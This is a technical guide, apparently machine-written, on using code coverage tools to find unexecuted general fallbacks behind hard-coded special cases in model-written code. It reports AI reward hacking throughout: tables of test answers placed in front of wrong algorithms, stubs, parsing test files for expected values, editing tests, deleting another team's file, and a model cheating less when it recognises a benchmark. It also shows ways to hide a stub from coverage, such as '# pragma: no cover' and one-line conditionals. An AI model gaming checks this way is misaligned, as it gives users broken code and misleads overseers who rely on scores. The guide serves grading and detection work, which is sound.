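# Using code coverage to find unexecuted general fallbacks in model-written code

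## Special cases, general fallbacks and the tests that grade them

Code coverage is a record of which parts of a program executed during a particular run, usually a run of its tests. Programmers mostly use it to find code that their tests never execute. When a fixed set of tests decides whether a language model's program counts as correct, the model can pass with code that handles only the inputs in those tests, while the code meant for all other inputs is faulty, or just a placeholder, and never runs. A coverage tool running alongside the tests will show that this code was not executed.

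### How a fixed set of tests scores a submission

A typical coding task comes with a written description, a reference solution (a trusted implementation, which the model should not be able to access) and some unit tests. A unit test runs one piece of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The model writes its own solution, the submission, and a script runs the tests on it. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) observes that nearly all coding benchmarks count a task as solved once the submission passes a test suite that the benchmark's makers fixed at publication. Training can work the same way. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes tasks in which a model received a partly implemented code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. Passing earned reward, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior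 more likely. Grading tests are the fixed tests that determine the score or the reward.

How much does a pass guarantee? Yao and colleagues put the answer in terms of sets. Let B(T₀) be the behaviour that the grading tests assert, B(P) the behaviour that the task description requires, and B(G) the behaviour of the reference solution. For a well-formed task,

B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

The left-hand inclusion holds because the tests check only part of what the description requires. The right-hand one holds because a correct reference solution does everything the description requires and also has some incidental behaviour. For example, if the task is to count the primes below n, the description may not specify the result for an input of 10.5, but the reference solution will still do something with it. A passing submission is only guaranteed to agree with the task on B(T₀), so any defect must lie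 in B(P) \ B(T₀), the behaviour that the task requires but no test checks.

That gap can be wide even in benchmarks designed to avoid weak tests, such as DeepSWE, one of the benchmarks Yao and colleagues audited. One of its tasks involved saving snapshots in gzip, a common compressed format, but the official test checked only that one compressed stream was shorter than another. One submission passed by cutting the end off a valid stream whenever it was too long, which left output that was no longer valid gzip. This is reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the intended task.

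### A table in front of a faulty algorithm

Suppose the task is to write a function `count_primes(n)` that returns the number of primes below n, and a model submits this:

```python
KNOWN = {10: 4, 100: 25, 1000: 168}

def count_primes(n):
    if n in KNOWN:
        return KNOWN[n]
    count = 0
    for k in range(2, n):
        if all(k == d or k % d for d in (2, 3, 5, 7)):
            count += 1
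    return count
```

The grading tests call the function with n = 10, 100 and 1000 and expect 4, 25 and 168. All three pass.

The first two lines of the body are a special case, which is code that handles only particular inputs. It can list those inputs, as here, or test for them, for example by checking whether n is a power of ten. The five lines starting at `count = 0` are the general fallback, the branch meant to handle every input that no special case catches. They go through the whole numbers from 2 to n − 1 and count each k that is 2, 3, 5 or 7, or that is divisible by none of those four numbers.

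A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 catches every composite below 11² = 121. The fallback wrongly counts 121 as prime, but only once n reaches 122, because `range(2, n)` stops one short of n. It is therefore correct up to n = 121 and returns 31 instead of 30 at n = 122. It goes on to count 143 (11 × 13) and 169 (13 × 13), and by n = 1000 it would count 63 composites and return 231 instead of 168. It never rejects a real prime, so nothing offsets the excess, and the submitted function is wrong for every n above 121 except 1000, where the table supplies the answer.

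Without the table, the tests at 10 and 100 would still pass, because the fallback is correct for those inputs, and only the test at 1000 would fail. You can't tell this from the score. With the table in place, the grading tests require only that the last five lines be valid syntax. A model could replace them with `return 0`, a stub (a placeholder for an implementation), and the submission would get the same score.

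Special cases are not suspect in themselves. Programmers write them all the time, often for speed. If the same table came before a fallback that tries every divisor up to the square root of k, it would be an ordinary fast path. The program would return the answers for three popular inputs at once and compute the rest correctly but more slowly. Deleting the table would then slow the program without changing any result, whereas deleting it from the submission above would change the result at n = 1000, because the submission's algorithm cannot produce that answer.

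But the deletion test can miss a wrong fallback. If the table and the grading tests had both stopped at 100, removing the table would not have changed any test result, and the fallback would still be wrong at 122. A legitimate fast path needs a fallback that is correct on inputs outside the table, and agreement on inputs inside the table is only partial evidence of that. Checking whether the table's keys match the test inputs doesn't help much either, because powers of ten are natural choices for both a table of prime counts and its tests.

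### Two senses of "dead"

Programmers use "dead" for both unexecuted and unreachable code, which a grader needs to distinguish. Code is unexecuted if no test under consideration runs it, though some input might reach it. Code is unreachable if it cannot run on any input.

The three grading tests never execute the fallback in `count_primes`, but a call to `count_primes(11)` would. By contrast, a line added below `return count` would be unreachable, and no test could execute it, because the function always returns first. Whether reachable code is unexecuted depends on the set of tests. A fourth test at n = 11 would execute the fallback, but the fallback's code would be unchanged and it would still return 31 at n = 122.

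The difference matters to users because asking this function for the primes below 5,000 will run the fallback, while no call will ever run a line below the final `return`.

Coverage shows which parts of the submission the tests executed. The grading tests for `count_primes` execute only the first two lines of its body. Tools can report coverage by line, branch or path. Coverage does not show whether the code that ran is correct, or whether the code that did not run could have run.

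### How often models write such code

Modern AI agents hard-code solutions to the automated tests that check their work, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. It is much harder to say how often they do this, because most published rates count something broader than special-casing.

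Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported this behaviour in early 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning and actions of a stronger OpenAI model during its training on coding tasks and flag signs of cheating. They often traced smaller bursts of flags to strategies such as "writing stubs instead of real implementations when unit test coverage is poor". They seem to use "coverage" loosely to mean how much the tests check, rather than a coverage tool's output. In one case, the model had to update a genetic algorithm, a program that improves candidate solutions by scoring their "fitness". The tests expected only a resulting fitness of zero, so the model made every fitness zero and stubbed other functions.

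Another of their cases is closer to `count_primes`. After repeatedly failing to write a correct solution, the model returned the status codes that the tests expected: a timeout where a test expected a timeout, and success otherwise. This is a special case in front of a stub, but any test that expected success would have executed the stub, so a coverage report would probably have shown no gap. An unexecuted fallback is one form of special-casing, and a grader who looks only for unexecuted code will miss others. In a third case, the model's submission parsed the test file at runtime and extracted the expected values, so its source code did not need a table of them.

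A broken fallback behind a passing score need not be deliberate either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, including inadequate test coverage. Each kind has its own flawed verifier (the program that checks submissions), which is compared with a "secure" one. The researchers measured reward hacking by the difference between the two verifiers' rewards, and found that many of the apparent hacks in one training run were honest but buggy attempts that thin tests had let through. A small model, Qwen 3 4B, achieved a high pass rate on the inadequate-coverage exploit this way. It tended to write code that failed on edge cases even when it was trying to solve the problem properly. The fallback in `count_primes` could also be an honest mistake, since a programmer in a hurry might well believe that four divisors are enough.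 The table in front of it looks more suspicious, but neither the score nor the coverage record can establish whether the model meant to cheat.

The audit by Yao and colleagues is the best guide to how many passing submissions are wrong for any reason. Their system writes new tests from the task description, keeps those that the reference solution passes, and runs them on submissions that have already passed the grading tests. Across five benchmarks and 4,487 passing submissions from frontier models, it found 1,545 (34.4%) that violated a requirement of their task. Removing those lowered the share of all attempts that count as solved from 50.6% to 33.2%. The audit looks specifically for special-casing of tested inputs, stubs behind what the paper calls a "tested veneer", and "ghost branches", which are code paths in the submission that the grading tests never execute. It also looks for ordinary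 defects, and the 34.4% includes all of these. One failure, which seems to be a plain oversight, was a routine for assigning values to array slices that went wrong only when the values came from the same array.

Rates of deliberate cheating vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA gives more of Gray Swan's figures in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026): 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

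These rates cover a wider range of behavior than special-casing. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan's definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one scenario, which involved no special-casing, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is more relevant because agents can easily hard-code test cases in its environment, but its measure also includes agents that edit the test files.

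Cheating rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the two Claude models on a different set of tasks and found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, compared with Gray Swan's 4.1% for both. On one task built to tempt the model, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but if the effect is real, a low rate on a recognisable test of honesty may not carry over to ordinary grading tests. On a more ordinary programming task from TerminalBench 4.0, with the target score raised to make an honest pass harder, Fable 5.2 produced a solution that included "a bunch of optimisation tailored to the eval set".

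## What line, branch and path coverage each record

A coverage tool can show that the grading tests never enter the fallback in `count_primes`, but how clearly it shows this depends on what it counts. The body of the function has seven executable lines, numbered here for reference:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    if n in KNOWN:                                        # 1
        return KNOWN[n]                                   # 2
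    count = 0                                             # 3
    for k in range(2, n):                                 # 4
        if all(k == d or k % d for d in (2, 3, 5, 7)):    # 5
            count += 1                                    # 6
    return count                                          # 7
```

### Lines and branch outcomes

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that at least one test runs. If T is the set of tests and L the set of executable lines,

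line coverage = |{ℓ ∈ L : some test in T runs ℓ}| / |L|.

L excludes comments, blank lines and bare `else:` lines. *NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to score a system that generates tests with language models.

Branch coverage looks at decisions, the points where control can go more than one way. Each way out of a decision is a branch outcome. If B is the set of all of them,

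branch coverage = |{b ∈ B : some test in T takes b}| / |B|.

When every decision has two outcomes, |B| is twice the number of decisions. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) counts outcomes this way in compiled Java programs. `count_primes` has three decisions and so six outcomes. The `if` conditions on lines 1 and 5 can each be true or false, and the `for` on line 4 can start another iteration or leave the loop.

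| Inputs run | Lines | Branch outcomes | Outcomes not taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 100, 1000 (the grading tests) | 2 of 7 | 1 of 6 | line 1 false, both at line 4, both at line 5 |
| the grading tests and 3 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 6 | line 5 false |
| the grading tests, 3 and 20 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | none |

At n = 3 the loop runs once, with k = 2. Two is prime, so the condition on line 5 is true and every line has now run, but the function has not rejected a number. Line coverage can't show this because rejecting a number means skipping line 6, and no other line runs in its place. At n = 20 the loop reaches k = 4, and the condition on line 5 is false.

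One coverage criterion subsumes another if satisfying the first guarantees satisfying the second. Branch coverage subsumes line coverage, which *Prime Path Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) explains using the control-flow graph. The nodes of this graph are blocks of code that always run from start to finish, and its edges are the possible moves between them. Tests that take every edge must also visit every node. Line coverage does not subsume branch coverage, as the second row of the table shows.

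This guarantee applies only to full coverage, and partial percentages don't follow any such order. A worse submission can even score higher, so which code went unexecuted matters more to a grader than how much. If the model had replaced lines 3 to 7 with `return 0`, the grading tests would cover 2 of 3 lines and 1 of 2 branch outcomes, up from 2 of 7 and 1 of 6.

The guarantee also requires the tool to count every edge, and some tools leave out exceptions. *Coverage Counters*, part of the documentation for the Java coverage tool JaCoCo, lists `if` and `switch` statements as branches and excludes exception handling. Suppose a Java submission looks up its answer inside a `try` block and puts a stub in the handler for failed lookups. If no lookup fails during grading, JaCoCo would report no missed branch for the handler, and the unexecuted stub would show up only in the line or instruction count.

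### How the tools know what ran

Python's interpreter can notify a tool each time a line runs. coverage.py, the usual coverage tool for Python, traditionally handled these notifications with a trace function that records the file and line number. *Faster branch coverage measurement*, by the tool's author, Batchelder, calls this simple and effective but inefficient, because the interpreter keeps calling the function for lines already recorded. Python 3.12 introduced an interface, `sys.monitoring`, that lets a tool turn off the notification for a line after the first one. According to its change history, coverage.py has used this interface by default on Python 3.14 and later since June 2025, where the other settings permit it.

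The tool also needs a list of the lines that could have run. It gets most of this list from a table of line numbers that Python stores with the compiled program, and any line in the table that no test executed counts as uncovered. For branches, it records pairs of line numbers (the line just left and the line just entered) and compares them with the pairs that the program's syntax allows.

Coverage.py counts whole files, so its totals differ slightly from those in the table above. The `KNOWN = ...` and `def` lines run when the tests import the file, so the grading tests execute 4 of 9 lines. With branch measurement on, coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* gives the percentage as the lines and branch destinations executed, divided by the total number of both. That is (4 + 1) / (9 + 6), or 33%. The version with `return 0` would get (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 71%.

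In compiled languages, the compiler can instead put the recording code into the program itself. GCC, a widely used set of compilers for C, C++ and other languages, does this when run with the `--coverage` option. According to GCC's *Invoking gcov* (2026), the compiler then saves the program's control-flow graph and adds code that counts executions. After the tests, a companion program called gcov combines the graph with the counts and prints the source with a count beside each line that ran and `#####` beside each ordinary line that never ran.

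JaCoCo inserts probes into the bytecode that a Java compiler produces. Each probe is a few instructions that set one entry of an array to true. *Control Flow Analysis for Java Methods* (Hoffmann, 2011) explains why JaCoCo needs few probes. In its example, a method calls `b()` if a condition is true and `c()` otherwise, then calls `d()`. JaCoCo puts one probe between `b()` and `d()`, one between `c()` and `d()`, and one at the method's exit. If the probe between `b()` and `d()` has run, then `b()` must have run and the condition must have been true, so neither needs its own probe. The added code makes classes about 30% larger and typically slows the program by less than 10%.

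This kind of inference can be wrong when an exception interrupts the code between two probes. The later probe never fires, so JaCoCo reports the instructions before the exception as unexecuted although they ran. JaCoCo reduces the problem by adding a probe between two lines when the second one calls a method, but that doesn't help with some exceptions, such as one from an invalid array index. So a fallback that crashes early can look as if it was never entered.

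### A fallback on the same line as its special case

The seven lines of `count_primes` owe something to layout. The whole body also fits into one conditional expression:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    return KNOWN[n] if n in KNOWN else sum(all(k == d or k % d for d in (2, 3, 5, 7)) for k in range(2, n))
```

This function returns the same results as before, including 31 at n = 122. Its line coverage under the grading tests is 1 of 1 because Python executes the `return` line on every call, even though it never evaluates anything after `else`.

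Branch measurement in coverage.py doesn't reveal an unexecuted fallback inside a conditional expression on the `return` line. Its documentation defines a branch as a line that could jump to more than one next line, and the `return` line can only exit the function. The tool therefore finds no branch and reports 100% coverage for the whole file. A model may write code like this without trying to hide anything, since many Python programmers like conditional expressions.

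The generator expressions (the parts of the form `... for d in ...`, which produce values one at a time) often end before going through all four divisors, because the built-in `all` stops at the first one that divides k. The coverage.py documentation still warns that an unfinished generator may show up as a partial branch. But according to its change history, the tool stopped marking unfinished generators, comprehensions and lambdas as missing branches in version 7.6.2 (October 2024). Older versions, and other tools that count exits inside the expression, can therefore find more than six outcomes in the original function. An older version might also have flagged the one-line submission by accident, because its generator never starts and so never finishes.

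Tools that record coverage within a line can show that part of the line did not run. GCC's manual includes a sample program with the line `int v = total > 100 ? 1 : 2;`, which uses C's form of a conditional expression. In the sample run, `total` is 45. The report gives the line a count of 1 with an asterisk, meaning that some block within it did not run, and the branch listing shows one side at 0% and the other at 100%. JaCoCo counts a line as executed once any of its instructions has run, but it colours the line yellow if others have not. The Clang compiler's coverage tool, llvm-cov, also reports coverage by region, according to Clang's *Source-based Code Coverage*. A region can be smaller than a line, and LLVM, the project that Clang belongs to, documents an option that prints a separate execution count for each region.

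| Tool | What it observes | A branch outcome is | One-line submission after the grading tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| coverage.py | moves from line to line in Python | a possible next line | full coverage, no branches |
| gcov | the compiled program's control-flow graph | a way out of a block of code | line executed, one branch at 0% |
| JaCoCo | Java bytecode | a way out of an `if` or `switch`, counted in bytecode | line executed, but only partly covered |
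| llvm-cov | regions and conditions in the source | the true or false side of a condition | line executed, fallback region at 0 |

The last three rows assume the same conditional is written in a language the tool supports. A grader who uses coverage.py on a Python submission has to split such expressions into ordinary `if` statements before measuring, or check for them separately.

### Conditions inside a decision

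A single `if` can also combine several tests. Suppose the model had started `count_primes` like this:

```python
    if n in KNOWN or n > 10**6:
        return KNOWN.get(n, 0)
```

The second line returns the table's answer if there is one, and 0 otherwise. An input of 10 makes the decision true and an input of 3 makes it false, so the tests cover both branch outcomes. But no test uses an input above a million, where the function returns 0.

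Each side of the `or` is a condition, and the whole expression is the decision. JaCoCo would report the omission in a Java version, because the compiler turns each condition into its own jump. A participant in the user-group thread *What kind of branching coverage is measured by Jacoco* (2016) counts four branches for an `if` with two conditions and six for one with three. Together, inputs of 10 and 3 would take three of the four.

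Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, asks for more. Rahman and colleagues note that DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, requires it at its most critical level. Kvalsvik (2025), in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, lists four requirements:

- The tests use every entry and exit point.
- Every decision takes every possible outcome.
- Every condition takes every possible outcome.
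- Each condition is shown to affect its decision's outcome independently.

The fourth requirement sets MC/DC apart. *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) defines it in terms of pairs of tests. If a decision computes f(c₁, …, cₘ), then for each i there must be two tests that differ in the value of cᵢ and the result of f but give every other condition the same value. In the example, 10 and 3 form such a pair for `n in KNOWN`. The pair for `n > 10**6` could be 3 and 2,000,000, and testing 2,000,000 would reveal the wrong answer.

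This strict version is called unique-cause MC/DC, and it needs at least N + 1 tests for N conditions. The masking version also lets other conditions change as long as they can't affect the result, and according to Kvalsvik it needs ⌈2√N⌉ tests. For nine conditions, that means 10 tests for unique-cause MC/DC and 6 for masking. GCC has measured the masking version since GCC 14, released in 2024.

Kvalsvik also gives an example in which a condition takes an outcome that MC/DC doesn't count. The decision is (x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄) and x₅, and the test sets x₂ and x₅ to true and the rest to false. The program evaluates x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, then skips x₅ because the second bracket is false. A tool that only records outcomes counts all four, but MC/DC counts only x₃ false and x₄ false, because the second bracket makes the decision false whatever x₁ and x₂ are.

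A decision in this sense can appear outside a branch. The model could write `known = n in KNOWN or n > 10**6` on one line and `if known:` on the next. A tool that checks only the `if` would find one simple condition and miss the two joined by `or`. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) rejects the reading that only branch conditions count as decisions, because DO-178C treats any true-or-false expression as one.

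Line coverage already shows the gap in the original `count_primes`, so none of this is needed there. MC/DC becomes useful when the guard is complicated, as it may be if a special case uses several features at once to recognise test inputs.

### When every branch runs but the failing route does not

Branch coverage treats each decision separately. A fallback can work on its own and still fail after an earlier special case has changed something it relies on. Here is a version of the function with that fault:

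```python
def count_primes(n):
    divisors = (2, 3, 5, 7)
    if n % 10 == 0:
        divisors = ()
    if n in KNOWN:
        return KNOWN[n]
    return sum(all(k == d or k % d for d in divisors) for k in range(2, n))
```

The first `if` provides no divisors when n is a multiple of ten, on the assumption that every such n is in the table. The grading tests make both decisions true. Adding a test at n = 3, where both are false, completes line and branch coverage, and all four results are correct. But at n = 20 the first decision is true and the second is false, so the fallback has no divisors to try. It counts every number from 2 to 19 and returns 18 instead of 8.

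Kvalsvik's paper on prime paths has a C function of the same shape, taken from the computer scientist John Regehr. It sets a pointer to null if a > 10 and reads through the pointer if a < 20. Inputs of 5 and 25 together cover all four branch outcomes without error, but 15 would make the program read through a null pointer.

Path coverage is the criterion that requires the missing combination. If Π is the set of complete routes from a function's entry to an exit,

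path coverage = |{π ∈ Π : some test in T follows π}| / |Π|.

Full path coverage includes full branch coverage, because every branch outcome that can occur lies on some complete path. If the last line counts as a single step, the faulty function has four paths, one for each combination of its two decisions. The tests have covered two, and n = 20 covers a third. No input can cover the fourth, which needs a number that is in the table but not a multiple of ten.

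Such a route is infeasible. Infeasible routes differ from unreachable code because each line on the route may run on some input, but no input runs them all in that combination. Tools can sometimes detect infeasible routes. Zhang and colleagues collect the conditions along a route and pass them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. If the solver proves that no such values exist, they exclude the route. They skip loop bodies because analyzing them would take too much computation. Single branch outcomes can also be infeasible, and Rahman and colleagues keep these in the denominator, so some programs can never reach 100% by their measure.

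### Why nobody measures every path

Loops make full path coverage impractical. In the original `count_primes`, an input of 20 runs the loop 18 times. The control-flow graph allows the condition on line 5 to be true or false each time, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sequences of outcomes. Only one is feasible, because k always takes the values 2 to 19 in order and the condition depends only on k.

Because n has no upper limit, the ratio above has an infinite denominator, even without the infeasible routes. Every n from 2 upwards that isn't in the table runs the loop n − 2 times, so it follows a route that no other input shares. Covering every feasible route up to n = 122 would expose the wrong answer there, but only because it would run the function on almost every number up to 122.

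One practical substitute is to limit the number of loop iterations. With at most two iterations, `count_primes` has eight routes: one through the table, one that skips the loop, two with one iteration and four with two. Only four are feasible, and none of them takes the false outcome at line 5, because the loop doesn't reach a composite number until its third iteration. A tester could therefore cover every feasible route within the limit and still have less than full branch coverage.

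### Prime paths

Prime path coverage does not require choosing a limit, because a program has finitely many prime paths even when it loops. A simple path is a route through the control-flow graph that visits no block twice, and a simple cycle is a route that returns to its starting block and repeats no other block. *Efficient Prime Paths Generation* (Ruszil, Roman and Polański, 2026) defines a prime path as a simple cycle, or a simple path that cannot be extended at either end without repeating a block.

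`count_primes` has ten, if each numbered line counts as one block:

| Prime path (line numbers) | What happens | Smallest n ≥ 2 that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | the table supplies the answer | 10 |
| 1, 3, 4, 7 | the loop never starts | 2 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | the first number is counted | 3 |
| 4, 5, 6, 4 | a number is counted | 3 |
| 5, 6, 4, 7 | the last number is counted | 3 |
| 5, 6, 4, 5 | another number follows a counted one | 4 |
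| 6, 4, 5, 6 | two numbers in a row are counted | 4 |
| 4, 5, 4 | a number is rejected | 5 |
| 5, 4, 7 | the last number is rejected | 5 |
| 5, 4, 5 | another number follows a rejected one | 6 |

The grading tests cover one of the ten prime paths. Adding the input 3 raises this to four, and then adding 20 raises it to eight. In the remaining two, the loop never starts or ends on a rejected number, and the inputs 2 and 5 cover these. In general, prime path coverage requires tests that skip each loop, run it once and run it repeatedly, where the program allows. It would also have required the failing combination in the function with the empty divisors. Kvalsvik shows that prime path coverage subsumes MC/DC.

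GCC has measured prime paths since release 15. The programmer compiles with `-fpath-coverage`, and gcov's `--prime-paths` option reports how many paths the tests covered. Related options list each uncovered path with its lines in order and the outcome needed at every decision, which is most of what a programmer needs to write the next test. To keep overhead low, the compiler tracks each path with one bit. When execution enters a block, the added code records the paths that end there, drops those the program has just left, and starts those that begin there.

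But prime paths can multiply too, since n consecutive `if`–`else` statements produce 2ⁿ of them. GCC stops analysing a function for path coverage once its running count passes a limit, 250,000 by default. Eighteen consecutive `if`–`else` statements exceed that limit, and a long chain of separate special cases could plausibly do so too. Kvalsvik cites a 2009 comparison in which prime paths found more defects than the other criteria tested but had a worse cost-benefit ratio, and he writes that industry does not yet use them widely.

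### Path profiling

An older technique, published by Thomas Ball and James Larus in 1996, counts how often a program follows each of a limited set of paths. It cuts every loop at the point where control returns to its start, so that one long execution becomes a series of short paths without repetition. It then numbers the edges so that each short path has a different sum. The running program keeps this sum in a variable and increments the counter for that sum at the end of each short path. Kvalsvik notes that this can add about as much overhead as counting blocks or edges while providing far more information.

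Cutting paths this way gives `count_primes` seven short paths. Four begin at the function's entry, where the program answers from the table, skips the loop, counts the first number or rejects the first number. The other three begin at the top of the loop, where the program counts a number, rejects one or leaves the loop. An input of 20 produces 19 short paths in a row. One counts the first number, seven count later numbers, ten reject a number and the last leaves the loop. This input and the grading tests together cover five of the seven short paths. An input of 2 would cover the sixth. The seventh, rejecting the first number, is infeasible because the first number is always 2.

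Unlike prime paths, these short paths don't record what happened in the previous iteration. Two counted numbers add to the same counters whether they are consecutive or have a rejected number between them. The profile also records how many times each path ran, which GCC's path coverage doesn't. For the grading tests alone, it would show three runs of the path through the table and zero of the six other paths.

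## How to measure a submission's coverage under its grading tests

Running the grading tests once with branch measurement on is usually enough to find an unexecuted fallback. Most of the work is making that run match the one that produced the score. Yao and colleagues give the AI agent in their audit detailed instructions for finding ghost branches, and a human grader or a script can follow the same steps.

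### Reproducing the graded run

An instrumented run is a run of the tests with a tool recording which code executes. It says something about the score only if everything else matches the original grading, including the library versions, the test files and the command. Benchmarks built on code repositories usually supply this environment as a container image, a snapshot of an operating system with the necessary software installed. The submission is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, and it applies to one particular version of the repository, called the base commit. For a Python task the procedure goes like this:

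1. Start the benchmark's own container and check out a fresh copy of the base commit.
2. Apply the exact patch that the model submitted.
3. Put the grading tests in place the way the official grader does, and run the official command without a coverage tool. If a submission that originally passed now fails, sort that out first.
4. Run the same tests under coverage.py, with `coverage run --branch -m pytest` followed by the names of the tests, and then `coverage json`.
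5. Compare the result of each test with its result in step 3.
6. Restrict the report to lines that the patch added or changed, and list everything there that no test reached.
7. Run the grading tests on the base commit without the patch.

The order of steps 2 and 3 can matter. On one task in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes taken from real repositories, the official grader applies the model's patch and then restores its own copy of the test file. If the model edited that file, this discards its edits, and reversing the order would mean measuring a different program. The patch may also touch files that the grader doesn't restore. Yao and colleagues treat it as an immediate red flag if a patch changes existing tests, loosens build or type-checking settings, or adds a `conftest.py` hook that the task didn't ask for (pytest, the usual Python test runner, loads that file automatically).

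Step 5 exists because measuring coverage can change a program's behaviour. Tracing slows the program, so a test with a time limit may start to fail, or a submission with its own one-second timeout may take a different branch. A Python program can also detect a trace function by calling `sys.gettrace()`. If the coverage tool can't be added to the official command, the agent makes its own copy of the repository, wraps the command there, and confirms that the tests still give identical results.

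### What the unpatched code adds

Suppose the repository already had a `count_primes` containing only the five faulty lines, and the task was to fix it. The tests at 10 and 100 would pass before the model changed anything. Yao and colleagues discount such tests because they verify nothing about what the submission adds. These tests can still catch a submission that breaks something. Only the test at 1000 distinguishes a fix from no fix, and a submission can pass it just by adding a table entry.

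This version of the example also shows a weakness in step 6. The model's patch adds three lines (the table, the `if` and the `return KNOWN[n]`), and all three run. A report restricted to added lines shows 100% line coverage and omits the fallback, because the model didn't write it. The only sign of the problem is that the new `if` condition was never false. For each branch outcome that never occurred, a grader should therefore check the code it leads to, even if the model didn't write that code.

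### Listing what no test reached

The agent's list covers every arm of an `if`, `match` or `switch`, every early return, error path and exception handler, and every loop that might run zero times. Most of these show up in a coverage report as an unexecuted line or a missing branch, but a grader has to check both because coverage.py doesn't list missing branches inside code that never ran. Under the grading tests, its text report lists lines 3 to 7 of `count_primes` as missing but omits the decisions on lines 4 and 5. A grader who looked only for missing branches could therefore overlook a fallback that never ran at all. The JSON report is better for this purpose. It counts lines and branches separately and, according to coverage.py's source code, also lists each file's executed and missing branches and gives figures for each function.

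Full branch coverage doesn't show that any test made a loop run zero times, so that case needs a separate check. A loop that runs eighteen times enters its body and later exits, so both branches count as taken even if no test used an empty range. The prime paths described earlier distinguish the two cases, but in Python it is simpler to add a temporary line to the audit copy that records whether the range was empty.

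### Fallback coverage

The figure that matters most here is the coverage of the fallback itself. If F is the set of executable lines in the general fallback and T the set of grading tests,

fallback coverage = |{f ∈ F : some test in T runs f}| / |F|.

The same ratio works for branch outcomes. Including the outcome that leads into the fallback helps, because a stub such as `return 0` contains no decisions and would otherwise have no outcomes to count. In the original `count_primes`, the grading tests cover 0 of 5 lines and 0 of 5 outcomes in the fallback. A test at n = 3 would raise this to 5 of 5 lines and 4 of 5 outcomes, and a test at n = 20 would cover the remaining outcome.

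Coverage tools can't identify which lines are the fallback, so the grader has to mark them. This is easy in `count_primes` but can take some judgement in a large patch with several layers of special cases. If a fallback shares a line with its special case, the grader has to use outcomes or regions instead of lines.

High line coverage for a whole file can hide a fallback that the tests never run. Suppose `count_primes` is in a file of 200 executable lines, and the grading tests run every line except the five in the fallback. Line coverage of the file is then 97.5%, even though coverage of the fallback is zero.

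The grader should also leave out definition lines, which run at import. The coverage.py page *FAQ and other help* explains that these lines can give a file a moderate coverage total before anyone has written a test. If the model had moved the five lines into a helper function that was never called, counting the `def` line would give the fallback 17% coverage (1 of 6 lines). If the helper contained only `return 0`, its coverage would be 50%.

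### Which test reached the fallback

A coverage report normally merges all the tests in a run. Suppose the model added a test file that calls `count_primes(20)`, and the grader ran every test in the repository instead of only the grading tests. The report would show the fallback as fully covered, even though no grading test ran it.

Coverage.py can record which tests ran each line by storing a context, a label for whatever was running when the line executed. With pytest-cov, a plugin that connects coverage.py to pytest, the option `--cov-context=test` labels each line with the tests that ran it, and a test with several sets of inputs gets one label per set. According to coverage.py's *Measurement contexts*, code that runs before any test is recorded under an empty context. Limiting the report to named tests therefore removes most of the lines that ran only at import.

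Contexts also let the grader compute fallback coverage from only the tests that fail on the unpatched code. If every test that enters the fallback also passes on that code, no test that detects the fix has executed the fallback.

The faster `sys.monitoring` method can't record contexts, because it doesn't detect when a second test runs the same line. Coverage.py now falls back to the older method when the configuration enables contexts, according to its change history.

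### Exclusions inside the submission

Coverage.py leaves out any line with the comment `# pragma: no cover`, and if that line introduces a clause or a function, it leaves out the whole block. A model could write the function like this:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    if n in KNOWN:
        return KNOWN[n]
    else:  # pragma: no cover
        count = 0
        for k in range(2, n):
            if all(k == d or k % d for d in (2, 3, 5, 7)):
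                count += 1
        return count
```

The comment removes the fallback from the report. It also stops the `if` from counting as a branch, because only one of its destinations is left. After the grading tests run, coverage.py reports 4 of 4 lines executed and 100% coverage.

The comment isn't proof of bad intent. It Will Never Work in Theory's *What Code is Deliberately Excluded From Test Coverage, and Why?* (2021) describes a study of 55 Python projects, more than a third of which deliberately excluded code from coverage. The developers excluded defensive and debug-only code, among other things, and three quarters of the excluded code was excluded from the start. A model that learned from such projects may well add the comment out of habit.

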